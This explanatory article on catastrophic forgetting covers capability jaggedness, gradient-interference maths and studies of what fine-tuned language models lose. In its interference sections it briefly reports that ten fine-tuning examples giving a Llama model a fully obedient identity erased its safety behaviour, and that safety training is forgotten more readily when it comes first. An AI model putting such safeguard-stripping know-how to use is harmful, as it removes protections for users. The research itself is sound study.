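# Catastrophic forgetting and specialization in continually learning AI models

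## Uneven abilities and models that keep learning

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier skills that can happen when a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, is trained on something new. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, it remains just as hard to avoid in modern language models. It is an obstacle to continual learning, in which an AI system is lastingly changed by its experience in use. Current models already have uneven abilities, and a system that kept learning at work could also become uneven by getting very good at one job while losing skills the job never calls for.

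### Capability profiles and jaggedness

A model's capability profile is its set of scores across many skills. Researchers call a profile jagged when the model's strengths and weaknesses do not match what people find easy or hard. Hans Moravec described this mismatch in 1988, when he pointed out that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation while basic perception took a great deal. The word "jagged" goes back to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who in 2023 studied how AI affected the productivity of knowledge workers. They found that whether AI could take over a task had little to do with how difficult people thought the task was.

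Nobody had a standard way to measure jaggedness until Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a preprint from Google DeepMind, proposed one. Their method compares a model with a group of people, task by task. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

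z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 2 means the model scored two standard deviations above the average person in the comparison group. The method caps z-scores in both directions, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extreme superhuman score doesn't outweigh the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores across all tasks. A model has an index of 0 if it is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

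Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two Google models and two tests, a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). Humans averaged 6.24 points in the contest, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| Model | Contest score | z | Puzzle score | z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
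| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, but it improved more on the one where the older model was weak, so its average went up and its jaggedness went down. Two tasks are far too few to show that Gemini became less jagged overall, so the example only illustrates the method. Because the index ignores gains above the cut-off on each task, it can fall even while the gap between the model's best skills and the rest is widening. A list of mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, may also give a different result from a list of practical skills or of the jobs people use AI for.

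OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, but passed only 4.8% of its attempts at realistic tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. That test requires a model to go through a client's records, find issues the client may have overlooked and produce reliable tax work. Strict marking explains part of the gap. An attempt passes only if it reaches 95% on the marking scheme, and even the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed just 10.8%. Astra's abilities look more even on a common scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* used an index from the research group Epoch AI, on which Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

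### How a model gets its skills

A neural network consists of many connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network gives useful answers. Nearly everything a language model can do without looking something up depends on these weights.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data or tasks. Its two main forms are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. In RL, the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program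 scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Attempts produced by the current version of the model are called on-policy data, and training on them affects how much a model forgets.

Developers can leave the main model's weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is cheap and handy for a small correction, though it would take an unmanageable number of notes to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

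After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle, in which a company collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version and tests it before releasing it. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is reading from a separate store of notes. Companies have good reason to keep the weights fixed. If every conversation changed them, malicious users could teach a model to be racist, and enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training.

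### What counts as continual learning

Any system that undergoes lasting updates during deployment, the period when people are using it, is a continual learner in the loose sense. Doing it well is a matter of degree, and a useful working definition sets three conditions:

1. The system updates constantly while in use, and the updates last.
2. It learns useful knowledge and skills efficiently, without needing huge numbers of examples.
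3. It does not catastrophically forget what it could already do.

Researchers use the word "forgetting" for cases where a later change overwrites an existing ability, so they would not apply it to a lesson that is lost because a chat session ended. People do not fully meet the third condition either, since unused skills fade, but human forgetting is usually gradual.

Several parts of an AI system can change in this way:

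- the weights, through any of the training methods above;
- the context window, meaning the text that a model can take into account at one time, which may include a record of earlier attempts;
- memory banks, where the system keeps notes or compressed data and looks them up when needed;
- the scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that decides when to call it and what to do with its answers;
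- the tools that the model can use, including any that it writes for itself.

Weak forms of continual learning are therefore already common. Many coding assistants keep a file of lessons about a project and read it at the start of the next session. Lasting changes to the weights are much rarer, although Cursor, which makes programming software, has used RL on its users' coding sessions to update its Composer model as often as every five hours. The difference matters for forgetting because someone can delete a note that misleads a model, but a change to the weights may damage skills that nobody was checking at the time.

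### The dispute over learning on the job

Much of the recent debate goes back to a June 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with the show, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips, and rated them five out of ten. His main complaint was that the models never got better with practice, even though they may start out better than an average person at many tasks. A human editor notices many small things about the audience and the host and is far more useful after six months than on the first day, while the user of a model can only keep rewriting the instructions.

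Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next one, and argued that no set of notes would be good enough. Models pick up a user's preferences within a session but lose most of them when it ends, and a written summary tends to leave out why a decision was made. Patel thought there was an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job on the spot as easily as a person does. The essay also predicted that models would then become much more valuable, partly because copies could pool what they had learned.

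Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that the gap between how people and models learn is one of degree. People on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and RL can do roughly the same. Greenblatt said models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but that both weaknesses are shrinking. Greenblatt also suspected that simple fine-tuning with a little RL would solve the podcast tasks, and that no company had yet made this into an easy-to-use product. If that is right, continual learning could arrive through steady improvement of existing methods, though Patel saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into current models.

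People at AI companies have sounded more optimistic. Transformer reports that in August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "some evidence" that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. Neither supported his remark with results that outsiders could check.

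### What the laboratories have released since

Google has published two designs that change weights during use. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, combines fast layers that change immediately with slow layers that stay stable to prevent forgetting. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of what leading models are thought to have. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". The benchmarks did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings.

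Nvidia has tried another method, described by S&P Global (2026), in which a model keeps training on the text it is reading, so that a long document changes its weights. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. He called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. As a founder, he has an interest in that claim, which still needs to be demonstrated in a large language model. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* found no frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, that could learn from experience by changing its weights.

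Learning through notes has progressed faster. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* described an experiment with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game that is unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played it up to 30 times in a row and could take notes between attempts. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert player reached. The models rarely tried new decks and kept making the same tactical mistakes.

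That result was out of date within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares the last two games of a ten-game run with a run of only two games. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five extra objectives from the longer run in one version of the test, while other leading models gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have since done even better. The comparison with people is rough because Epoch AI measured human learning as the difference between a player's first and last games, which may make the human gains look larger than they were.

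Other tests support this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the model needed fewer moves than the human baseline to solve levels of unfamiliar puzzle games. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* finds that the speed of learning within a long task has doubled roughly every three months across generations of leading models. So the strong form of Patel's complaint no longer holds, at least for tasks where written notes can hold most of what there is to learn. In the board game, practice could not overwrite any other skill because the weights stayed fixed throughout. That risk would remain for a system that stored its experience in its weights.

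Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning at its weaknesses until none were left. Experience could instead make a model more uneven, by improving the skills that a job uses and weakening the others.

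## How training on new data damages old skills

Many skills in a neural network depend on the same weights, so changing those weights to learn something new can disturb old skills. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. A training step moves all the weights slightly against the gradient, which lowers the loss on that batch.

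When a company fine-tunes a model only on insurance claims, the loss measures only how well the model handles claims. It doesn't penalize an update that improves this skill but ruins the model's French. The problem is milder in pre-training, which mixes all kinds of text, because a later French passage can repair the damage done by a chemistry passage. Fine-tuning on claims alone prevents these repairs because the data contains no French.

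### The first demonstration

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe the damage could be (French, 1999, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*). They taught a small network the 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it knew them thoroughly. Then they trained it only on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the new sums, its score on the old ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and after 15 it was zero.

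French traces the damage to the shared weights, which also allow a network to apply its knowledge to new cases. Some early remedies reduced forgetting by making the network's internal patterns for different items overlap less, but the networks became worse at generalizing.

Catastrophic forgetting is part of a wider problem that researchers call the stability-plasticity trade-off. A network needs plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to keep what it already has (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013, *The stability-plasticity dilemma*). Catastrophic forgetting comes from too much plasticity. Too much stability leads to entrenchment, where early learning makes later learning hard. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) write in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* that ordinary networks tend to be too plastic, meaning that a single update can change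 a network's behavior considerably. Such a network may still need a great many examples to learn anything well.

### How much one training step costs an old skill

A standard approximation from calculus, the second-order Taylor expansion, estimates the damage from one step of training on new data:

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_newᵀ H_old g_new)

The symbols mean the following:

- L_old is the loss on examples of the old skill, and ΔL_old is how much it changes. A positive change means forgetting.
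- η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
- g_old and g_new are the gradients of the old loss and the new loss, both measured before the step. Each is a list with one number per weight.
- g_old · g_new is their dot product. To get it, multiply the two numbers for each weight and add up the results.
- H_old is the Hessian of the old loss, a table that describes how sharply that loss curves as the weights move. The small ᵀ turns g_new on its side so that the whole product comes out as a single number.

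Training on the new data improves the old skill when the dot product of the two skills' loss gradients is positive and damages it when the dot product is negative.

The curvature term matters most when the model has already mastered the old skill. The loss on that skill is then at a minimum, where the gradient is zero and the dot product disappears. Changing the weights still raises the loss, except in flat directions, and raises it more where the curvature is greater. Mirzadeh and colleagues use this to bound the damage from a whole course of training at half the largest curvature times the squared distance the weights have moved. They also warn that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad for large moves.

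### A worked example

A simple example is a model with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), whose input x also consists of two numbers. The model multiplies each input number by its weight and adds the results, so its prediction is w · x. The loss on an item is half the squared error.

The weights start at (1, 0). The old item has input (1, 0) and target 1, which the model predicts exactly. The new item has input (1, 1) and target 3. The model predicts 1, so the error is −2 and the loss is 2. For this kind of model, the gradient is the error times the input, which gives −2 × (1, 1) = (−2, −2). With a learning rate of 0.5, one step adds (1, 1) to the weights, making them (2, 1).

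| Weights | Old prediction (target 1) | Old loss | New prediction (target 3) | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before the step | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 1), after the step | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 2), fits both items | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The model now gets the new item right but the old one wrong. Because the old error was zero, g_old was (0, 0) and the dot product term is zero. The old loss curves only in the direction of w₁, with a curvature of 1, so the second term is ½ × 0.5² × (−2)² = 0.5, which accounts for all of the old loss in the table.

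The weights (1, 2) would have answered both items correctly, so the model had enough capacity for both. It forgot the old item because it trained on the new one alone, and the quickest way to fix the new item changed a weight that the old item needed. Alternating between the items would have avoided this. Starting from (2, 1), each round of one step on the old item and one on the new cuts the error on the old item by a quarter and leaves the new item correct, and the weights approach (1, 2).

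Training on the new item changes the old prediction by the learning rate times the new item's error times the dot product of the two inputs. That dot product is 1 when the new input is (1, 1) and 0 when it is (0, 1). Training on (0, 1) would change only w₂, which the old item does not use, so the old prediction would stay the same whatever the new target was.

Smaller steps do not prevent the forgetting, because training still ends at (2, 1). With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step takes the weights to (1.5, 0.5), where the old prediction is already off by 0.5. The old gradient is now (0.5, 0) and the new one is (−1, −1), so their dot product is −0.5, and from then on the two gradients conflict. Curvature causes the damage in the first step, while the negative dot product causes most of it in the second.

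### Interference in language models

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the dot product on Qwen and Llama models with up to 7 billion weights. They gave each model a set of questions and trained it on the ones it got wrong. Among the questions it had answered correctly, they took those with a negative dot product and compared the third with the strongest conflict to the third with the weakest. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model forgot 36% of the questions in the strong-conflict group and 0.9% in the weak-conflict group. Most of the other comparisons also showed more forgetting in the strong-conflict group, but one Llama model forgot similar shares of a set of medical questions in the two groups, 12.6% and 11.1%.

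Even when the model answers correctly, the loss is above zero, since the model may have given the answer only 60% probability. The gradients can therefore conflict from the first step. Yang and colleagues also looked at each weight's share of the dot product. Typically, 50% to 75% of the weights moved in a direction that hurt the old knowledge and the rest in a direction that helped it. The harmful changes were larger in total.

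*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the components that two tasks shared, froze them, and trained the remaining weights on one of the tasks. For every model and pair of tasks, performance on the other task was between 2% and 84% better than with ordinary fine-tuning. Some of that gain may have come simply from changing fewer weights, but the result fits the idea that much of the interference comes from changes to shared components.

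How a model learned an old skill also affects how easily it loses it. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained small image classifiers on two tasks in a row, with or without settings that favor wide, gently curved valleys in the loss. Forgetting of the first task was 4.8 on their measure when only the first task used these settings, and 12.5 when only the second did. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same reasoning to fine-tuning on one task after another. Models tended to forget more when safety training came first than when capability training came first, and sharper curvature after safety training could explain this. So training on a new task may damage some old skills much faster than others, even when the task uses none of them.

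### Model size and spare capacity

Interference is weaker in larger models. With more weights, two gradients are more likely to be close to perpendicular, which makes their dot product small. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) adds that a wide network has room to learn common tasks almost completely, after which the gradients from those tasks are weak and overwrite little else. The researchers trained simple networks on a mixture of common and rare tasks, and in one test withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little of it whenever it appeared and lost it before it came back, while wide networks kept most of what they had learned and built on it. Among OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights, the larger ones also had less interference.

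The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that today's language models go through several different stages of training, which could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. It concludes that size and broad pre-training have greatly reduced interference without eliminating it. The experiments by Huang and colleagues support this for tasks that recur, even rarely. A deployed model that learns from one job is more at risk of forgetting, because its gradients are strong while the job is new and any skill the job never uses gets no further training.

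A model can also forget because it lacks room for new skills, as Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, the small pieces into which language models divide text. This left it so full that it could not improve its Spanish without losing some of its English. A model trained on far less text for its size could improve its Spanish and keep its English when training also penalized changes to its old predictions.

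In another test, a model with 2 million weights learned to add, reverse digits, sort digits and do addition modulo 1,000, one task after the other. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on each earlier task. When the training included examples of earlier tasks that the model had generated itself, it retained all four skills. As in the two-weight example, the model had enough capacity for every task, but ordinary training didn't use it. Marek and colleagues therefore argue that stability and plasticity are not always in tension, and that a model can have both if it has spare capacity and its loss covers the old data as well as the new.

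### Erased skills and skills out of reach

The formula predicts how much worse a model will do on an old task, but not whether the model has lost the knowledge behind it. The model may still hold that knowledge in its weights and fail to use it, much as a person can know a name but be unable to recall it.

Small networks gave early signs that seemingly forgotten knowledge can survive. French reports that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, though later work found that some forgetting went deeper. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) give the example of shuffling the order of the signals that reach a network's final layer, which makes its accuracy collapse even though every signal is still there.

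Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a network retains of an old task. They leave the network unchanged and train a simple classifier to solve the task from the network's internal signals. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) used this method on two kinds of image classifier and came within about one percent of the original accuracy. *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) looked for individual visual features that seemed to have vanished from image models. A simple transformation of the signals recovered many of them, but recovery became somewhat harder as the models learned more tasks.

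Probes can make forgetting look shallower than it is, because the probe itself learns from examples of the old task. The clearest example is a small study, *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026). Their image classifier scored 55% on its first task, then 0% after learning nine more. A new final layer raised the score to 42%, which they take as evidence that most of the knowledge had survived. But a probe on the network's earliest layers reached 67%, well above the network's original score, so it cannot have only read out a stored solution. Those layers detect general features such as edges and textures, which the probe used to learn the task afresh.

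Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether a model that can no longer answer old questions has lost the facts. They taught a language model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Next they retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. If it had lost the facts, retraining on one half could not have supplied the answers to the other. The model answered about 96% of the test questions correctly, even when the retraining came after it had finished learning about the new people.

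Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly lost its alignment with the task, or its ability to apply what it knew to the question it was asked. They found something similar with safety training. Training a Llama model on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten examples of refusals raised the score back to about 99%.

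According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan showed in 2024 that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities without retraining. Their explanation is that a model infers from the prompt which task to do, and fine-tuning makes it too quick to infer the new one. For example, a model fine-tuned on customer emails might respond to a logic puzzle as though it were a complaint. Wording that makes the old task unmistakable can then bring back the skill.

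### How a model can hide and erode the same facts

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people erases much of its earlier knowledge within a few hundred steps, before it has learned much about the new people. This seems to contradict the findings above, but such an early fall in accuracy does not by itself show whether facts were erased or hidden. Palit and colleagues have since shown that a very similar fall can reverse itself.

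In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on facts about two groups of invented people. The groups shared no answers. For example, their hometowns came from separate lists of cities. The researchers then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's lists. Recall of the first group collapsed at once, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though the new training data did not include the first group. After that, recall declined slowly and did not recover again.

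The collapse and the slow decline have different causes. Questions about hometowns look much alike, so the model's internal representations of these facts share a common part. Early in training, the new examples all push that part towards the second list of cities. The representations of the old facts move with it by an amount that depends on the overlap, just as the old prediction did in the two-weight example. The model then answers old questions with cities from the second list, although the differences between its representations of the old facts are still intact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with its answers and training reverses it. Meanwhile, the representation of each old fact also drifts a little in its own direction, and these small changes add up to cause the lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift, the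 collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The researchers repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, a conventionally pre-trained language model with about a billion weights. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen details, recall of real facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were about real products and their makers, recall did not recover. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift remained useful and training never reversed it. Removing the strongest single direction of change from each weight update restored most of the old facts, which means the model still stored them.

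Most jobs are full of regularities that a model can exploit, so they resemble the real products more than the invented people. A skill that a job has made inaccessible may therefore stay inaccessible for as long as the job continues. The evidence comes from one fairly small model and from individual facts, and broader skills such as reasoning may behave differently.

A low score in a capability profile can thus mean that a skill is out of reach or that it has eroded, and users get the same bad answers either way until someone tries a remedy. If the skill is out of reach, the model's profile has become more jagged, but its knowledge has hardly changed. The score understates that knowledge, and a new prompt or a few examples may restore the skill. If the skill has eroded, the model has to learn it again from suitable data, and that training can damage other skills in turn.

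## What fine-tuned models lose and how the loss is counted

A model's average test score can stay the same while the model forgets much of what it used to get right. If it loses twelve correct answers during fine-tuning and gains twelve new ones, the average stays the same, but anyone who relied on one of the lost answers is worse off. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one American president does not make up for having forgotten another, so they compare a model's answers to each question before and after training.

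### Counting question by question

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and gets 70 right before fine-tuning and 70 right afterwards. The questions could divide like this:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 58 | 12 |
| Wrong before training | 12 | 18 |

Forgetting, written F, is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share that go from wrong to right. Both are 12 out of 100 here, or 0.12, so they cancel out in the average. Earlier research on continual learning used "backward transfer" for the net change in a task's score, with a negative value for forgetting. By that measure, this model's backward transfer would be zero.

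Some of the changes come from luck. A model that doesn't know an answer can still guess it, and may guess differently the next time. Harmon and colleagues assume that the model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. With four options, random guessing produces three wrong answers for every right one. The 30 wrong answers therefore suggest about 10 lucky ones, and the model really knew about 60 of the 70 answers it got right. To estimate how much forgetting is due to luck, they multiply the share of lucky answers before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

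F_chance = ((1 − a_pre) / (k − 1)) × (1 − a_post)

a_pre and a_post are the shares of correct answers before and after training. In the example, F_chance is (0.3 / 3) × 0.3 = 0.03. Subtracting this from 0.12 leaves a corrected F of 0.09, which is 15% of what the model really knew. The correction for backward transfer is the same size, so corrected backward transfer is also 0.09.

This correction is probably too small. It applies the same 30% chance of turning wrong to lucky guesses as to other correct answers, but a model that guesses again will be wrong three times in four. If the model knew the same 60 answers after training and guessed again at the other 40, an average of 40 × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5 correct answers would turn wrong by chance, rather than 3. As a check, Harmon and colleagues counted only the questions on which repeated runs of the same model agreed. The pattern across models and subjects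 was much the same, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the exact size of any one loss.

Losses and gains also cancel out in real models. s1.1-14B is a Qwen 2.5 model trained further on a small set of reasoning examples. Its score on liberal arts questions, corrected for guessing, was 78.9% both before and after that training, even though it lost correct answers on 5.4% of the questions and gained them on 5.3%.

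### Losses in widely used models

Harmon and colleagues measured corrected forgetting in nearly 30 models by comparing each with the version its developers started from. They used about 100 small tests, grouped into broad areas such as logic and science. They call a loss low if it is below 10% of the questions, moderate between 10% and 20%, and high above that.

Most of the losses were low or moderate. After instruction tuning, which teaches a pre-trained model to follow requests, the Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights lost 8.2% of the questions and gained 11.0%, while a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights lost 10.8% and gained 11.4%. After further pre-training on computer code, the same Qwen model lost 7.6% and gained 6.2%, because practice with code did little for most other skills. Earlier studies, many of which trained models on one task after another, had mostly reported heavier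 forgetting.

The losses were largest in general knowledge and in a category the researchers call culture, and the gains were largest in mathematics and logic. After instruction tuning, the Llama model lost 20.6% of the general knowledge questions and 25.3% of the culture questions. In multiple-choice mathematics, it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%. The culture category has only two tests, one about sports and one about recommending films, so it is weak evidence about culture more broadly.

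How a model's capabilities change overall depends heavily on the training. The table shows the share of questions two models got right before and after training, with the correction for guessing. QwQ-32B is a Qwen model trained with RL to reason at length. OpenMath2 is a Llama model with 8 billion weights, trained on a large collection of mathematics problems.

| Skill area | QwQ-32B before | QwQ-32B after | OpenMath2 before | OpenMath2 after |
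|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 79.5% | 87.0% | 64.5% | 34.1% |
| Culture | 78.9% | 59.8% | 79.1% | 6.5% |
| Logic | 74.4% | 86.7% | 42.5% | 18.3% |
| General knowledge | 69.4% | 65.2% | 60.8% | 25.3% |
| Language | 60.2% | 60.6% | 39.9% | 18.1% |
| Liberal arts | 81.9% | 86.1% | 64.6% | 25.5% |
| Science and technology | 69.7% | 85.0% | 45.5% | 17.0% |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 64.4% | 92.2% | 30.5% | 15.0% |
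| Mathematics, written answers | 18.7% | 72.3% | 3.7% | 16.5% |

QwQ-32B improved in most areas, especially where it had been weakest. Its scores ranged from 18.7% to 81.9% before training and from 59.8% to 92.2% afterwards, so its raw scores became more even. OpenMath2 got worse in every area except written mathematics, where its score more than quadrupled. Its score on multiple-choice mathematics halved. The model is unlikely to have forgotten its mathematics, since it got better at solving written problems, so much of this fall probably comes from how it handles multiple-choice questions.

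Harmon and colleagues saw failures of this sort when they read individual answers. A model trained on code might answer a question about the president of the United States and then continue with lines of code. Other models gave the value of the right option, such as a number, when the instructions called for its letter. Models with extra pre-training on code or mathematics seemed to have forgotten a great deal when the prompt was an ordinary chat request, but much less when it began with a few solved examples.

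The researchers also had another language model pick out the answers, in case their software had missed correct ones. This made the worst outlier less extreme, but the overall trends stayed the same. Weaker instruction-following therefore accounts for some, but not all, of the measured forgetting.

### Heavier losses in specialist models

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in models with narrower training. Their main interest in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* was restoring lost skills, but they first measured the losses. They compared 19 specialist models with the general-purpose models each was fine-tuned from. Eight of the specialists had learned mathematics through SFT, eight programming and three nutrition. General abilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average. The table gives some of the results, each averaged over the specialists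 in that field.

| Specialists | General ability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Following exact instructions | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Mathematics | Labeling the answer in the question's language | 90.6% | 50.2% |
| Programming | Following exact instructions | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| Programming | Answering questions in a conversation | 95.9% | 62.2% |
| Programming | Reasoning about actions and plans | 77.0% | 65.9% |
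| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| Nutrition | Noticing that a text is not about food | 98.8% | 22.6% |

Individual models could do far worse than the average. One programming specialist with 14 billion weights lost 73.4 points on the conversation test.

The researchers trained the nutrition models themselves, so the training procedure is known in detail. They made ten passes through 40,000 English descriptions of meals, updating every weight in the model. Training cut the models' average error in estimating carbohydrates, fat, protein and energy by more than half, from 35.3 to 16.4.

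The prompt instructed the models to reply in the language of the meal description and to flag any text unrelated to food. Tang and colleagues then replaced the meal descriptions with ordinary requests. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B flagged 99.6% of these requests as unrelated to food. After fine-tuning, it flagged 10.7% and produced an estimate for the rest. One nutrition model gave a carbohydrate figure for the text "Hello, world!".

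This failure is severe, but the test used the same prompt as the training, in which the slot for the description had always contained a meal. The result does not show how the model would respond to the same request in an ordinary chat. The two nutrition tests also raise the overall average loss, because every test counts equally even though only three of the 19 models were given these two. Without them, the average loss is 23.7 points, which is still far more than most of the models in the other study lost.

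### Why the two studies disagree

The counting method does not explain the difference. Tang and colleagues report the net fall in each score, which is losses minus gains. The share of questions that went from right to wrong must be at least that large, so counting question by question would, if anything, make their specialist models look worse.

Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what they tested. Four of the eight mathematics specialists tested by Tang and colleagues also appear in the study by Harmon and colleagues, where they lost between about 3% and 8% of the questions. Most of those questions test knowledge and reasoning, and the prompts explained in detail how to give the answer. Tang and colleagues tested whether models could follow unusual instructions, such as writing only in lowercase letters, or stay in the user's language. On these tests, the mathematics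 specialists as a group lost between 19 and 40 points. The four shared models may have done better than their group, but the comparison suggests that the same training can preserve most of a model's knowledge and still badly damage its ability to follow instructions.

The amount of training also matters. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on only a small set of reasoning examples, such as s1.1 and LIMO, forgot little in almost every area but also gained little outside mathematics. Among models with large training sets, the amount of data did not predict how much a model forgot. Some lost 3% of the questions and others lost well over 10%.

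Narrow training data seems to be a large part of the reason. Harmon and colleagues found that the reasoning models trained only on mathematics or code forgot more than those trained on a mixture. Two models specialized in code reasoning lost 17.7% and 14.9% of the questions. Forgetting was greatest in subjects far from the training data, such as liberal arts and general knowledge, where the new examples could do little to reverse it. However, the two groups also differed in model size and starting point, so the comparison was not controlled. The study found no consistent difference between models trained with SFT and those trained with RL, although other researchers have found a clear one.

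A model that learned from a single job would resemble the nutrition models in that it would repeatedly see one kind of request in one format. After only a few small updates, it might forget as little as s1.1 did, but it could forget more over a long run of them.

### Changes in behavior

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, tested knowledge and behavior in the same models. They adapted seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 4 billion and 80 billion weights, to legal or medical work. The SFT data consisted of 60,000 examples, half of them general. The models went through the data once, at one tenth of the learning rate used for the nutrition models. The data came from mixtures developed for industrial use, so this recipe is probably closer to what a careful company would do.

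Their tests cover three sides of a model:

- what it can do when someone asks in the best possible way, including knowledge, reasoning and coping with other languages;
- what it does by default, such as how long its answers are and which requests it refuses;
- how reliably it carries out instructions, for example by keeping to a format or remembering what a user said earlier.

Thede and colleagues report each change as a percentage of the original model's score, so a fall from 80% to 72% counts as −10% rather than −8 percentage points. This makes their figures look larger than they would in the other two studies, especially when the original score was low.

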